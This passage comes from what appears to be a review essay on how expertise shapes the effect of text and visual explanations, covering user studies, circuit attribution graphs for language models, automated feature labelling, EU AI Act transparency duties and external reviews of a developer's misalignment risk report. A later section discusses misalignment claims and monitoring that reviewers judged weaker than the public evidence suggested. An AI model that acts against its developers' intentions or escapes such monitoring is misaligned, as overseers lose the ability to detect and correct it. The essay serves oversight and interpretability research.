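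However, the measure of understanding favoured the sentence. Participants rated how far they agreed with three statements about why the system had picked the book. One statement was that it resembled books they had chosen, which the sentence had told them. The links in the graph stood for shared readers, so someone who read it correctly could reasonably conclude that other people's tastes had counted too. The two formats therefore differed in the reasons they gave as well as in presentation. The result for experts also doesn't show that they differ from novices, because a gap of the same size could easily be significant among 23 people and not among 11.

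### Words and pictures together

In *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) kept the content of the formats almost identical and tested understanding with questions that had right answers. A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows variables as nodes and the probabilistic dependencies between them as arrows. In one of their networks, a fictitious skin condition can result from visiting a certain beach or using a certain sunscreen, and people who visit the beach are more likely to use the sunscreen.

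Suppose a doctor learns that a patient used the sunscreen. In one version of the network, this raises the probability of the skin condition by 28 percentage points. A beach visit becomes more likely, which adds 32 points, while the sunscreen's direct effect subtracts 4. The bare diagram shows both routes but not which matters more.

Nyberg and colleagues recruited 124 people online and randomly assigned them to four groups of 30 to 32. The first group had only the diagram. The second also had a text box describing what each finding contributed and by which route. The third saw this information in the diagram, which used colours to show the size of each effect and animations to trace one route at a time. The fourth had both the text and the visual additions. Everyone had first taken a tutorial on Bayesian networks and answered at least half of its questions correctly, so even the beginners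 knew some of the notation.

The table shows odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2.4 means that if someone with the worse format has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, someone with the better format has a 71% chance.

| Questions about | Words v. diagram only | Pictures v. diagram only | Both v. diagram only | Both v. words | Both v. pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The impact of a finding | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
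| How findings interact | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Paths | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

All three kinds of explanation were clearly better than none. Combining them was better than pictures alone on questions about impact (p = .007). Nyberg and colleagues report that the combination also beat words alone on questions about paths (p < .05), but their appendix gives p = .075 for the same comparison. A one-sided test would halve the appendix value to about .04, which may explain the difference. Either way, the evidence on paths is weaker than the evidence on impact.

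People could look up the strength of a path, but no explanation significantly helped them with questions that required reasoning about a new path, such as what it would mean if the patient had also eaten an ice cream sold at the beach. There were only three of these questions, but they are the closest to what an expert does with a diagram.

The combined format presented nearly everything twice, but showed no sign of a redundancy effect. People who had both words and pictures rated the tasks as easier than people who had neither. In the soldering experiment, by contrast, apprentices learned less when they heard and read the same text. The results may differ because a coloured arrow shows where the route is, while a sentence describes how strong the route is and what it leads to. Participants could also replay the animations, so they didn't have to take in both versions at once.

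The text explanations had an advantage in this test because the questions were also in words. The text box might contain the phrase "greatly increases", which then appeared among the possible answers, while participants with the pictures had to translate a shade of green into that phrase. Nyberg and colleagues point this out, and add that the group with pictures happened to do worse on a test of spatial ability, although adjusting for this didn't change their conclusions.

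Nyberg and colleagues did not set out to vary expertise. Of the 124 participants, 58 had no experience with Bayesian networks, 37 had a little and 28 rated theirs as medium. The researchers report no comparison of how the formats worked at these levels, and suggest testing other groups, such as students learning to use the networks. The study is good evidence for giving beginners both formats, at least when the diagram is small. The researchers warn that their explanations would scale poorly because they describe every arrow on a path.

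### Patients, medical students and doctors

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) compared people with different levels of medical knowledge in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. They recruited 94 members of the public and, in a separate study with the same design, 69 medical students. Both groups read about fictitious patients whose risk of cancer had been estimated by QCancer, a statistical tool for doctors. One type of explanation stated how much the estimate would change if a single feature, such as smoking, were set to a healthy baseline. Some participants saw these changes in a bar chart, and others read the same changes in a list of sentences.

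Participants rated how well they understood the explanation from 0 to 10.

| Readers | Bar chart | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Medical students | 6.8 | 6.7 |

The public felt they understood the sentences better (p = .03), while the medical students rated the formats about equally. Chance could explain this apparent partial reversal, because the advantage of sentences differed between the groups by about 1.15 points, with a margin of error, implied by the published intervals, of about 1.24 either way.

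A bigger problem is that many of these people didn't understand the explanation. Rago and colleagues also asked them to pick the correct description of the percentages from four options. For this explanation, the reported odds correspond to about 24% correct answers among the public and 39% among the medical students, compared with 25% for guessing.

In one of Rago and colleagues' examples, QCancer puts a 65-year-old woman's risk at 31.9%. According to the explanation, difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.8%, her age by 28.7% and indigestion by 22.1%. With the other listed features, the changes add up to about 108%, because the method changes one feature at a time and leaves the rest as they are, so the effects overlap. A reader who reads these numbers as shares of the 31.9% may find the sentences clear and still misunderstand them. Rago and colleagues combined the chart and the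 sentences when they analysed this test, so it isn't known whether either format led to better understanding.

*ContextualSHAP* (2025) also relied on ratings and interviews to compare laypeople and doctors. Participants saw a SHAP chart alone, the chart with general explanatory text, and the chart with text written for the reader's context. Laypeople reported understanding more with the general text than with the chart alone, and most with the text written for their context. The doctors didn't find the text harmful but wanted it to be short.

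Doctors who know a disease well may still need help reading a SHAP chart. They may want the notation explained but not the symptoms, and asking them whether they want "more text" doesn't distinguish between the two. A short note on how to read the bars might help them as much as it helps a patient.

### Technical expertise as a moderator

Ul Ain and colleagues tested directly whether the effect of format depends on technical knowledge. Their system recommends videos and articles on concepts that students have marked as difficult. The visual explanations used colour bands, bar charts and a word cloud to show how closely a recommendation matched those concepts. The textual explanations gave the same information in template sentences. All 54 participants tried both formats and rated the system after each.

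Trust averaged 5.64 out of 7 with the visual explanations and 5.28 with the text. Satisfaction was also slightly higher with the visual explanations, at 4.21 out of 5 compared with 4.01. Ratings of control and transparency didn't differ significantly. Forty-six people said they preferred the visual format.

The researchers also measured how much participants knew about recommender systems and how familiar they were with data visualisation. Neither significantly changed the effect of format on any rating. Ul Ain and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the design was simple enough to understand without technical knowledge. Cognitive load theory would also predict little or no reversal with very simple material.

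This result counts against a large effect of expertise on which format people like, but not against a moderate one. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium overall difference between the formats, and it usually takes many more people to show that such a difference depends on expertise. They also did not test whether participants understood the recommendations correctly.

The visual version also displayed similarity scores from the start, whereas the textual version hid them behind a button. Several participants said they liked not having to click. Some of the preference for pictures may therefore come from seeing the main point immediately, which a designer could also achieve with one sentence.

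Combined explanations were popular in a larger study, but it involved only lay users. Szymanski, Conati and colleagues (2023), in *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, gave 262 people with experience of chronic pain an app that recommended ways to cope with it. Participants first saw either a textual or a visual explanation, and then a combination of the two. About 84% of those who started with pictures preferred the combination, as did 74% of those who started with text. Many said the pictures gave a quick overview but lacked detail, and some didn't see them as an explanation at all.

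Participants always saw the combined version second, after they had already practised with one of its two formats. Szymanski and colleagues did not measure understanding. They report that participants found the combination more useful, but this is hard to reconcile with their other figures. They split participants by "need for cognition", meaning how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. On a 100-point scale, people who enjoyed it less rated the combination an average of 1.6 points more useful than the single format, while people who enjoyed it more rated it an average of 3.9 points less useful. Those who enjoyed it more also trusted the combination less, though most of them still said they preferred it.

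That difference in trust is a reason not to assume everyone benefits from extra explanation, but need for cognition is not the same as expertise. A patient may enjoy thinking hard without knowing anything about pain management, and a tired specialist may not want to think hard.

### When the AI is wrong

Higher trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports a study of clinical decision support. When the AI's advice was wrong, people with purely textual explanations did much worse than people with saliency maps, which are visual explanations that highlight the parts of an input that influenced a prediction.

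When participants rightly disagreed with the AI, they rated less correct saliency maps as more useful. People may realize that something has gone wrong when a map highlights an irrelevant area. Ratings of textual and combined explanations did not show this pattern. A fluent sentence can provide a plausible reason for a wrong prediction, and the reader may have nothing to compare it with. Combined explanations did help when they were insightful.

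In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024), a study of chatbot-style search, participants rated answers as more useful with visual explanations when the explanations were accurate, but with textual ones when the explanations contained errors. On average, the format made no difference, and answers with no explanation scored highest.

These findings complicate the case for giving auditors text explanations. Text may help someone new to a diagram understand what it is supposed to show, but it may also make it harder to notice that the explanation is wrong. Nyberg and colleagues used only correct explanations in their comprehension test, so their results don't show how well people would catch faulty ones.

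### Which kind of expert?

The studies define expertise in different ways, and most of those that include experts rely on self-ratings.

| Study | Expertise compared | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021 | Lay and expert users | Understanding |
| Delarue and colleagues | Self-rated knowledge of AI | Agreement with statements about the system |
| Nyberg and colleagues | Not compared | Questions with right answers |
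| Rago and colleagues | Medical training, in separate studies | Self-rated understanding |
| *ContextualSHAP* | Doctors and laypeople | Self-rated understanding |
| Ul Ain and colleagues | Self-rated technical knowledge | Trust, satisfaction and other ratings |
| Szymanski and colleagues, 2023 | Not compared | Preference and other ratings |

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, distinguishes expertise in AI from expertise in the subject. It cites a study in which AI novices benefited less from explanations than experts did, but were more likely to be satisfied that they understood when they didn't. If that is common, satisfaction ratings will overstate how much explanations help novices.

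*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding AI-written text to visual explanations increased trust more among people who used AI often (p = .002), but the study's other measure of AI experience showed the opposite pattern. Using a chatbot often doesn't teach anyone to read a SHAP chart, so it is unclear which of the two measures, if either, captures the knowledge that matters here.

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, varied the material instead of using self-ratings. They asked 96 English speakers to judge whether an AI system had correctly classified handwritten digits, some ordinary and others from Kannada, an Indian script that participants were unlikely to know. The system explained each classification by showing three similar examples. With the Kannada digits, participants found it harder to tell right classifications from wrong ones and took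 longer.

Since the same people judged both scripts, differences in ability or education can't explain this result. Ford and Keane used only one format, but researchers could vary both format and knowledge by giving half the participants a written explanation instead. This would test only the effect of knowing the subject. Testing the effect of knowing the notation would require a diagram that some participants had learned to read beforehand.

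If unneeded support hurts experts as much as it does on average in education studies (d = −0.43), a study that shows each format to a separate group would also need roughly 85 experts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Rago and colleagues had 69 medical students in total.

The result closest to showing harm concerns whether to explain at all, not which format to use. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) cites a finding by Paleja and colleagues that experts can perform worse when an AI system explains itself. In the 2026 study, which had participants work with an AI agent on a shared task, the 14 who received no explanations averaged 125 points and the 24 who received them averaged 114, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .087). If the harm is real, it may come from having to follow an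 explanation while doing something else, as when Kalyuga's trained apprentices had to read a chart during a narration they couldn't stop. This might also affect someone monitoring an AI agent as it works, though not an auditor with a week to study a report.

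## What a reader must know to read a circuit graph

The charts and sentences in those user studies explained a prediction by its inputs, such as a borrower's income or a patient's age. A circuit explanation also describes what happened inside the model, so its readers have more to learn. One common format is the attribution graph, a diagram of the parts of a language model that were active on one prompt and their estimated influence on one another.

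*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) introduces these graphs with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes it with "Austin". A person would probably take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A model might do the same, or might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. Both methods give "Austin", so the researchers had to look inside the model to find out which one it used.

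### From a prompt to a drawing

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a series of layers and predicts the next token. Its neurons are a poor basis for a diagram because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, whose units they call features, to imitate the layers that contain the neurons. They penalised it for having many features active at once, which tends to make each feature easier to interpret. Their largest such network for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the word "Dallas" or mentions of Texas.

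To draw a graph, the researchers run the prompt and make a node for every active feature, every prompt token and each of the most likely next tokens. They add error nodes for whatever the replacement network fails to reproduce. Each arrow's strength is the activity of the source feature multiplied by the weight connecting it to the target.

Suppose a Texas feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that makes "Austin" more likely (these numbers are invented). The arrow between them has a strength of 4 × 0.5 = 2. A feature for naming capitals adds 1.2 and another feature subtracts 0.7, so the total is 2.5. If the Austin feature has a threshold of 1, it becomes active. Without the Texas arrow, the total would be 0.5 and the Austin feature would stay inactive.

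Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. Ignoring minus signs, they scale the arrows entering each node into shares that add up to 1. For each node, they multiply the shares along every path to the answer, then add the results. If the Texas feature provides 0.4 of the input to the "Austin" feature, which provides 0.5 of the input to the answer, that path counts for 0.2. A direct arrow from the Texas feature to the answer with a share of 0.1 would raise the Texas feature's total to 0.3. They remove nodes with low totals.

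Smaller graphs explain less. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from tokens and features still in the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. The default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a stricter one left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

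Finally, a researcher reads example texts that activate each feature, names the feature, and groups features that play a similar role on this prompt. Each group, called a supernode, appears in the published diagram as one labelled box.

### The Dallas circuit in three formats

Here is the main part of the Dallas graph after grouping but without labels. The words at either end are tokens and the letters are supernodes. The bottom row shows shortcuts.

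```
Dallas  --> A --> B --+
                      +--> E --> Austin
capital --> C --> D --+

A --> E     B --> Austin     D --> Austin
```

The labelled version has the same arrows.

```
Dallas  --> [Dallas]  --> [Texas] ---------+

+--> [say Austin] --> Austin
capital --> [capital] --> [say a capital] -+

[Dallas] --> [say Austin]
[Texas] --> Austin
[say a capital] --> Austin
```

A short paragraph could describe the same circuit, with some added facts about how far to trust the drawing:

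> (1) The word "Dallas" activated features related to Texas. (2) The word "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital. (3) Together, these two sets of features activated others that make "Austin" more likely. (4) "Dallas" also made "Austin" more likely through a route that skipped the Texas features. (5) When researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". (6) The diagram leaves out many weaker influences. (7) It does not show why the model used information from the word "Dallas" rather than another word. (8) It describes only this prompt, and the model may handle other questions about capitals differently.

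The table shows how much of this a specialist could work out without the paragraph.

| Sentence | From the bare graph | From the labelled graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Dallas" activated Texas features | Only that A activated B | Yes |
| 2. "Capital" activated features for naming a capital | Only that C activated D | Yes |
| 3. Both made "Austin" more likely | Only that B and D activated E | Yes |
| 4. One route skipped Texas | Only that one route skipped B | Yes |
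| 5. The California swap produced "Sacramento" | No | No |
| 6. Weaker influences are missing | Yes | Yes |
| 7. The reason for using "Dallas" is missing | Yes | Yes |
| 8. The graph covers one prompt | Yes | Yes |

No reader could infer sentence 5 from either drawing, because it gives the result of a separate experiment. Sentences 6 to 8 aren't in the drawings either, and a novice has no way of knowing that anything is missing. A specialist already knows their content from the method, so for that reader they are as redundant as a note on the holding contact is for an electrician.

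Anyone who knows some geography will be tempted to label B "Texas" in the bare graph, which would assume what the researchers wanted to find out. The arrows could look the same if B stood for southern cities in general, or for a memorised sentence. Guessing from how a person would do the task is risky with other prompts too. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, some for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. A specialist who expected the method taught in schools would label those nodes wrongly.

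### What a specialist already knows

A specialist knows that a label such as "Texas" is only a summary. Lindsey and colleagues call their labels "very rough interpretations". One of their Texas features responds to text about Texas law and government, a subject that has little to do with this question. It belongs in the group because its connection with Texas matters on this prompt.

By convention, "say" in a label means that the feature makes a particular output more likely. A novice could reasonably take "say a capital" for an instruction in the prompt. Readers can also easily miss that a feature active just before a word may make that word less likely. Lindsey and colleagues found one that is active when "Austin" is likely to come next but lowers its probability. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, though they are unsure.

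An arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" shows that one group contributed to the other in the replacement network. The original model may work differently, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in that model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. The California features in sentence 5 came from a matching prompt about Oakland.

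The researchers hold part of the model fixed while they change a feature, which guarantees that some of the effects on other features will match the graph, so they regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. Ameisen and colleagues also compared pairs of features more systematically. They found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. Graphs are therefore a good guide to the results of such experiments, but they can't replace them.

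Circuit graphs leave out more than pruning removes. Researchers deliberately omit "boring" features from the simplified diagrams, such as those that only register that a prompt is about numbers. Error nodes have no interpretation, and sometimes there are too many of them to trace a circuit. The graphs also treat attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, as fixed, so they can show that information from "Dallas" contributed to the answer, but not why the model moved it.

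Specialists also know that clear graphs are not typical. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as a way to "(partially) reveal" a model's internal steps. A specialist can list what the graphs leave out, but few other readers could.

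A circuit graph describes only one prompt. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) compares it to an execution trace, a record of what a program did on a single run. The Dallas graph shows how a model arrived at "Austin", but not directly how it stores facts about capitals. Researchers have since found the Texas step and the shortcuts in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, so the pattern isn't limited to Haiku.

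But a model that gets one capital right can get another wrong. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B such questions and switched off groups of its neurons one at a time. On the Dallas question, the model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. On a similar question about Georgia, it gave "Georgia" a higher probability than "Atlanta" in every test except the one where the researchers switched off a group labelled "state name bias". A reader who took the Dallas graph as a general account of how the model names capitals would have expected "Atlanta".

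### Reading graphs in general and knowing one circuit

All of this knowledge applies to any attribution graph. It is mostly about notation, and the rest is about the method behind the graphs. Knowing that Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step on the Dallas prompt applies only to one circuit. A specialist who opens a new graph knows how to read it but doesn't yet know what its circuit does.

An electrician usually finds a new drawing easier to read, because engineers build motor circuits from standard arrangements and mark the parts with standard symbols. Models have some recurring arrangements too. Lindsey and colleagues often found a shortcut alongside a longer path, as between Dallas and Austin. They also found "default" circuits that stay active unless something suppresses them. In Haiku, for instance, features for being unable to answer a question are active until features for a familiar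 name suppress them. A specialist may recognise such a pattern from the arrows, but the arrows don't show what the nodes represent, and there are 30 million features, too many to memorise.

If experts do worse with extra text because it repeats what they know, the kind of text matters more than the amount. For a specialist reading a new graph, a sentence explaining arrows or pruning would be redundant, but the label "Texas" would not. The labels may also be redundant for a researcher who has just spent a day on the Dallas circuit. If that researcher turns to the Oakland prompt, the arrangement is familiar and the new labels "Oakland", "California" and "say Sacramento" are enough. These predictions come from experiments on wiring diagrams and similar material, and nobody has measured the effect with circuit graphs.

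The papers researchers write for one another fit these predictions. Lindsey and colleagues provide an interactive version of each graph but warn that it takes time to learn, so they present all their main results in simplified, labeled diagrams. They evidently thought that even technical readers needed the labels, though their choice doesn't show that the labels improved anyone's understanding.

Specialists may also need details that would only burden a novice. If a label is a rough interpretation, a researcher checking the proposed mechanism has to see the evidence for that label. In the interactive graphs, examples of text on which a feature is active stay hidden until the reader hovers over its node. A reader who finds the Texas law feature this way can decide whether it belongs in the group.

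### Labels written by software

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that a researcher needs one to two hours to label a full graph. Making graphs has become easy. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit-Tracer*, released software for producing, annotating and testing them, and people had already generated more than 7,000 on the Neuronpedia website when Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote their review. At one to two hours each, labelling them all by hand would take one person at least four working years.

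Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic labels but generally found human-written ones more reliable. For grouping features, they found no automatic method that covered all the cases they needed. Researchers have since developed three methods for this work and tested each on the Dallas question.

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, November 2025) uses a language model to write variations on the original prompt and records how active each feature is on them. Fixed rules then sort and name the features. A feature that is always most active on the word "Texas" gets the label "Texas". A feature in a later layer that is most active on a minor word such as "is" gets a "say" label that includes the content word that follows. The result is a smaller graph of named supernodes.

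Birardi first evaluated these graphs on five prompts. The average completeness score fell only from 0.90 to 0.83, but the share of the prompt's influence on the answer that passed through the remaining features fell from 0.70 to 0.54. In a 2026 revision, Birardi and Gonçalo Paulo added swaps like the one from Texas to California. In all four subject areas, the labelled groups changed the answer to the intended one more often than randomly chosen features did, but they did so in most cases only for US states and books.

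A successful swap shows that a group does roughly what its label implies, but not that the label makes sense to a reader. Birardi's rules take each label from a single token, so a group for New York can be labeled "New" unless someone corrects it. The rules also depend on lists of English words, and the original version produced no valid groups for a French prompt.

ADAG, published in April 2026, works with a model's own neurons instead of features from a replacement network. It groups neurons that respond to the same parts of a prompt and have similar effects on the next word. Language models then describe what activates each group and what the group makes more or less likely, and condense the two descriptions into a short label.

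To score a description, Arora and colleagues give it to another language model, which predicts the group's behaviour from the description alone. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values. The researchers also switched off two whole groups as a test, and both results fit the labels. Without a group labelled "capital city first token", Llama answered the Dallas question with "Texas". Without one labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" became the next most likely answer.

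Patel and colleagues published a simpler method in August 2026. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describes each feature from five text examples and the words the feature makes more or less likely. It then sorts the descriptions into named supernodes. Labelling a heavily pruned graph costs a few cents. The method found the middle step in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, about US states and foreign countries. In two of the other three, it missed relevant features that were in the graph, and in the third, the graph didn't contain them.

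Patel and colleagues compared their groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature among ten that belonged to it. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group. The table shows these results alongside those for ADAG.

| Test | Human | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| ADAG: what activates a group (correlation) | 0.779 | 0.774 |
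| ADAG: what a group makes more or less likely (correlation) | 0.648 | 0.812 |
| Patel and colleagues: finding the feature (chance: 10%) | 66.6% | 80.8% |
| Patel and colleagues: finding the texts (chance: 50%) | 81.8% | 81.7% |

The automatic methods did about as well as people on two tests and better on the other two, but both comparisons gave the software an advantage. Arora and colleagues generated 20 candidate descriptions for each group and kept the highest-scoring one, but did not select among the human expert's descriptions in this way. The expert was also writing for a language model. A person who describes a group as "Texas" may leave out details that any human reader would fill in but that the model needs to make exact predictions.

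In the tests by Patel and colleagues, a language model wrote the descriptions of both the human and the automatic groups, so the results compare the groupings, not the quality of the human labels. The automatic method also groups features by the similarity of their descriptions, which is roughly what the first test rewards. People sometimes have good reasons to group features that don't look alike. In a graph about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues grouped a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to his name with other features because it did the same job on that prompt. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the arrows and the position of each feature, and that its labels for arithmetic are too coarse to capture the known structure.

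None of these evaluations tested whether people understood a graph better with the new labels. Experts supplied descriptions and groupings for comparison, but the scores came from language models and from experiments on the models under study. A description that helps a language model make predictions can confuse a person. ADAG's complete graph for the Dallas question includes a group labelled "Iowa Cedar Rapids", and its longer description mentions "Rapids" in relation to New York City. Switching the group off lowered the probability of "Austin" only from 96.5% to 96.1%. A specialist would probably ignore the group, but a novice might spend time trying to work out how Iowa relates to Dallas.

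## Circuit explanations for overseers, auditors and policymakers

Overseers, auditors and policymakers may all have to rely on circuit explanations. Overseers watch a system in use and judge whether it is behaving acceptably, auditors check whether the evidence supports a developer's claim, and policymakers decide what to require of developers. All of them may be novices at reading attribution graphs, but they need to know different things about a circuit, so one plain summary is unlikely to suit them all.

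### What each reader needs from the Dallas example

Suppose a publisher uses a language model to write captions for an atlas, and an editor oversees the model by approving each caption. When the model produces "Austin", a list of state capitals is more useful to the editor than any account of the model's features. A circuit explanation helps only if it tells the editor where to expect mistakes. The developer might explain that the model finds a city's state capital partly by first identifying the state, and that a model can go wrong at the last step, as Llama did when it preferred "Georgia" to "Atlanta". The editor would then look out for captions that name a state instead of its capital.

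An auditor might have to check a developer's claim that the model works out capitals from the state and doesn't just repeat a memorised sentence. Swapping Texas for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", which supports the claim for this prompt. The shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" counts against it, at least partly. The auditor needs to see both pieces of evidence, along with the example texts behind the "Texas" label. The auditor also needs to know how many other prompts the researchers tried and how many of those gave no clear graph, because the diagram alone doesn't show whether this result is typical or the best of many.

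A policymaker considering a rule that developers must trace the circuit behind certain decisions needs to know how often the method works, how much labour it takes and whether outsiders have enough access to the model's internals to repeat the work. Whether Texas features were active in one small model hardly matters for this purpose. Lindsey and colleagues reported a success rate of about a quarter in 2025. At that rate, developers could not have complied with a rule that required a clear graph for every prompt, though the rate may have risen since.

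People in the same job can differ in what they know. An auditor may be a former interpretability researcher who needs no key to the notation. Specialist and novice auditors need the same evidence about the California swap because they are checking the same claim. Research on expertise reversal applies only to how to present that evidence to each of them.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules on what companies must explain and to whom. The most relevant rules apply to high-risk systems, which include biometric identification and AI in some regulated products.

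Article 13 concerns deployers, the organisations that use a system. According to the *Article 13* page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a provider must supply instructions with "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that deployers can understand. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, help deployers interpret its output.

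According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must enable the people who oversee the system to, among other things, understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

Neither article mentions circuits or requires an account of what happened inside a model. An overseer can interpret a risk score correctly by knowing how often such scores are wrong, without knowing which features produced it. But Article 14 refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available". On one reading, a provider with a reliable method for explaining its model would find it harder to justify withholding that method from overseers. The article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate",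 though, which leaves much open to argument.

These duties are law but don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the starting dates of both articles but not their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The rules will generally cover a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly.

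The Act requires providers to write instructions for deployers and separate technical documentation, in a "clear and comprehensive form", for national authorities and the bodies that assess high-risk systems. Authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask for documents "in accessible language". The AI Office, an enforcement body within the Commission, has stronger powers over the systems it supervises. It can order a company to provide access to a system and explain it, and it can appoint outside auditors to help.

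The 2026 regulation also softened companies' duty to train staff. They no longer have to ensure that their staff are sufficiently AI-literate, but they must still take measures to support AI literacy, considering each person's technical knowledge and experience. A provider therefore can't assume that the person reading its instructions has learned any notation.

### What outside reviewers receive

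An auditor can't assess evidence that a developer withholds, even if it suits the auditor's knowledge well. Recent reviews by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, show how much access to evidence can vary.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developers' intentions) into eight claims. One is that pervasive, severe misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims use weaker terms, two saying "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". An auditor has to work out whether these four together justify the stronger conclusion. If four independent findings each halved the odds of a hidden problem, together they would cut the odds to a sixteenth. If all four relied on the same tests, together they might do little more than halve the odds. Someone who read only "very unlikely" in a summary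 would have no reason to check how well the other claims support it.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, less because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

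A member of the public who read the published report carefully could still have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. More expertise would not have helped, because the report lacked the relevant examples. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions.

Even if the internal report had contained the Dallas graph, the reviewers could only have judged whether the argument held together. They could not have used a document to repeat the California swap or to look for prompts on which the method had failed.

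METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which covers the risks of AI that automates AI research. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different subjects, so it is unclear how much the extra access contributed to this disagreement with Anthropic.

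METR's readers didn't get the same extra access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and policymakers who read the assessment have to accept METR's choice among them. In this case, commercial secrecy limited the detail policymakers received, regardless of how much they could have understood.

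Policymakers also get evidence as testimony. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) is a written account by METR's president of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also describes patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. That breadth suits policymakers, whose rules have to cover cases that haven't happened yet. An account of the Dallas circuit would similarly need to go beyond one prompt and describe how the method has performed in general.

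### Non-experts working with a model's internals

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a study of a browser tool, is the closest thing to a test of circuit explanations on non-specialists. It gave people without AI training two techniques that researchers use. The logit lens shows which words the model's internal state is closest to at each layer, as if the model had to answer early. Activation patching copies the state from one prompt into another to see whether the answer changes.

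For example, Llama 3.1 70B completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". A PatchLens user can run a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower and drag one cell of its grid onto the Colosseum grid, which changes the answer to "Paris". This is the same kind of test as the swap from Texas to California, but the user runs it instead of reading about it.

Before designing the tool, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens through a programming notebook. Logit lens results usually appear as a heatmap, a grid whose colours represent numbers. Ten of the 13 were "not at all" or "slightly" familiar with heatmaps, and participants struggled to relate the grid to the model.

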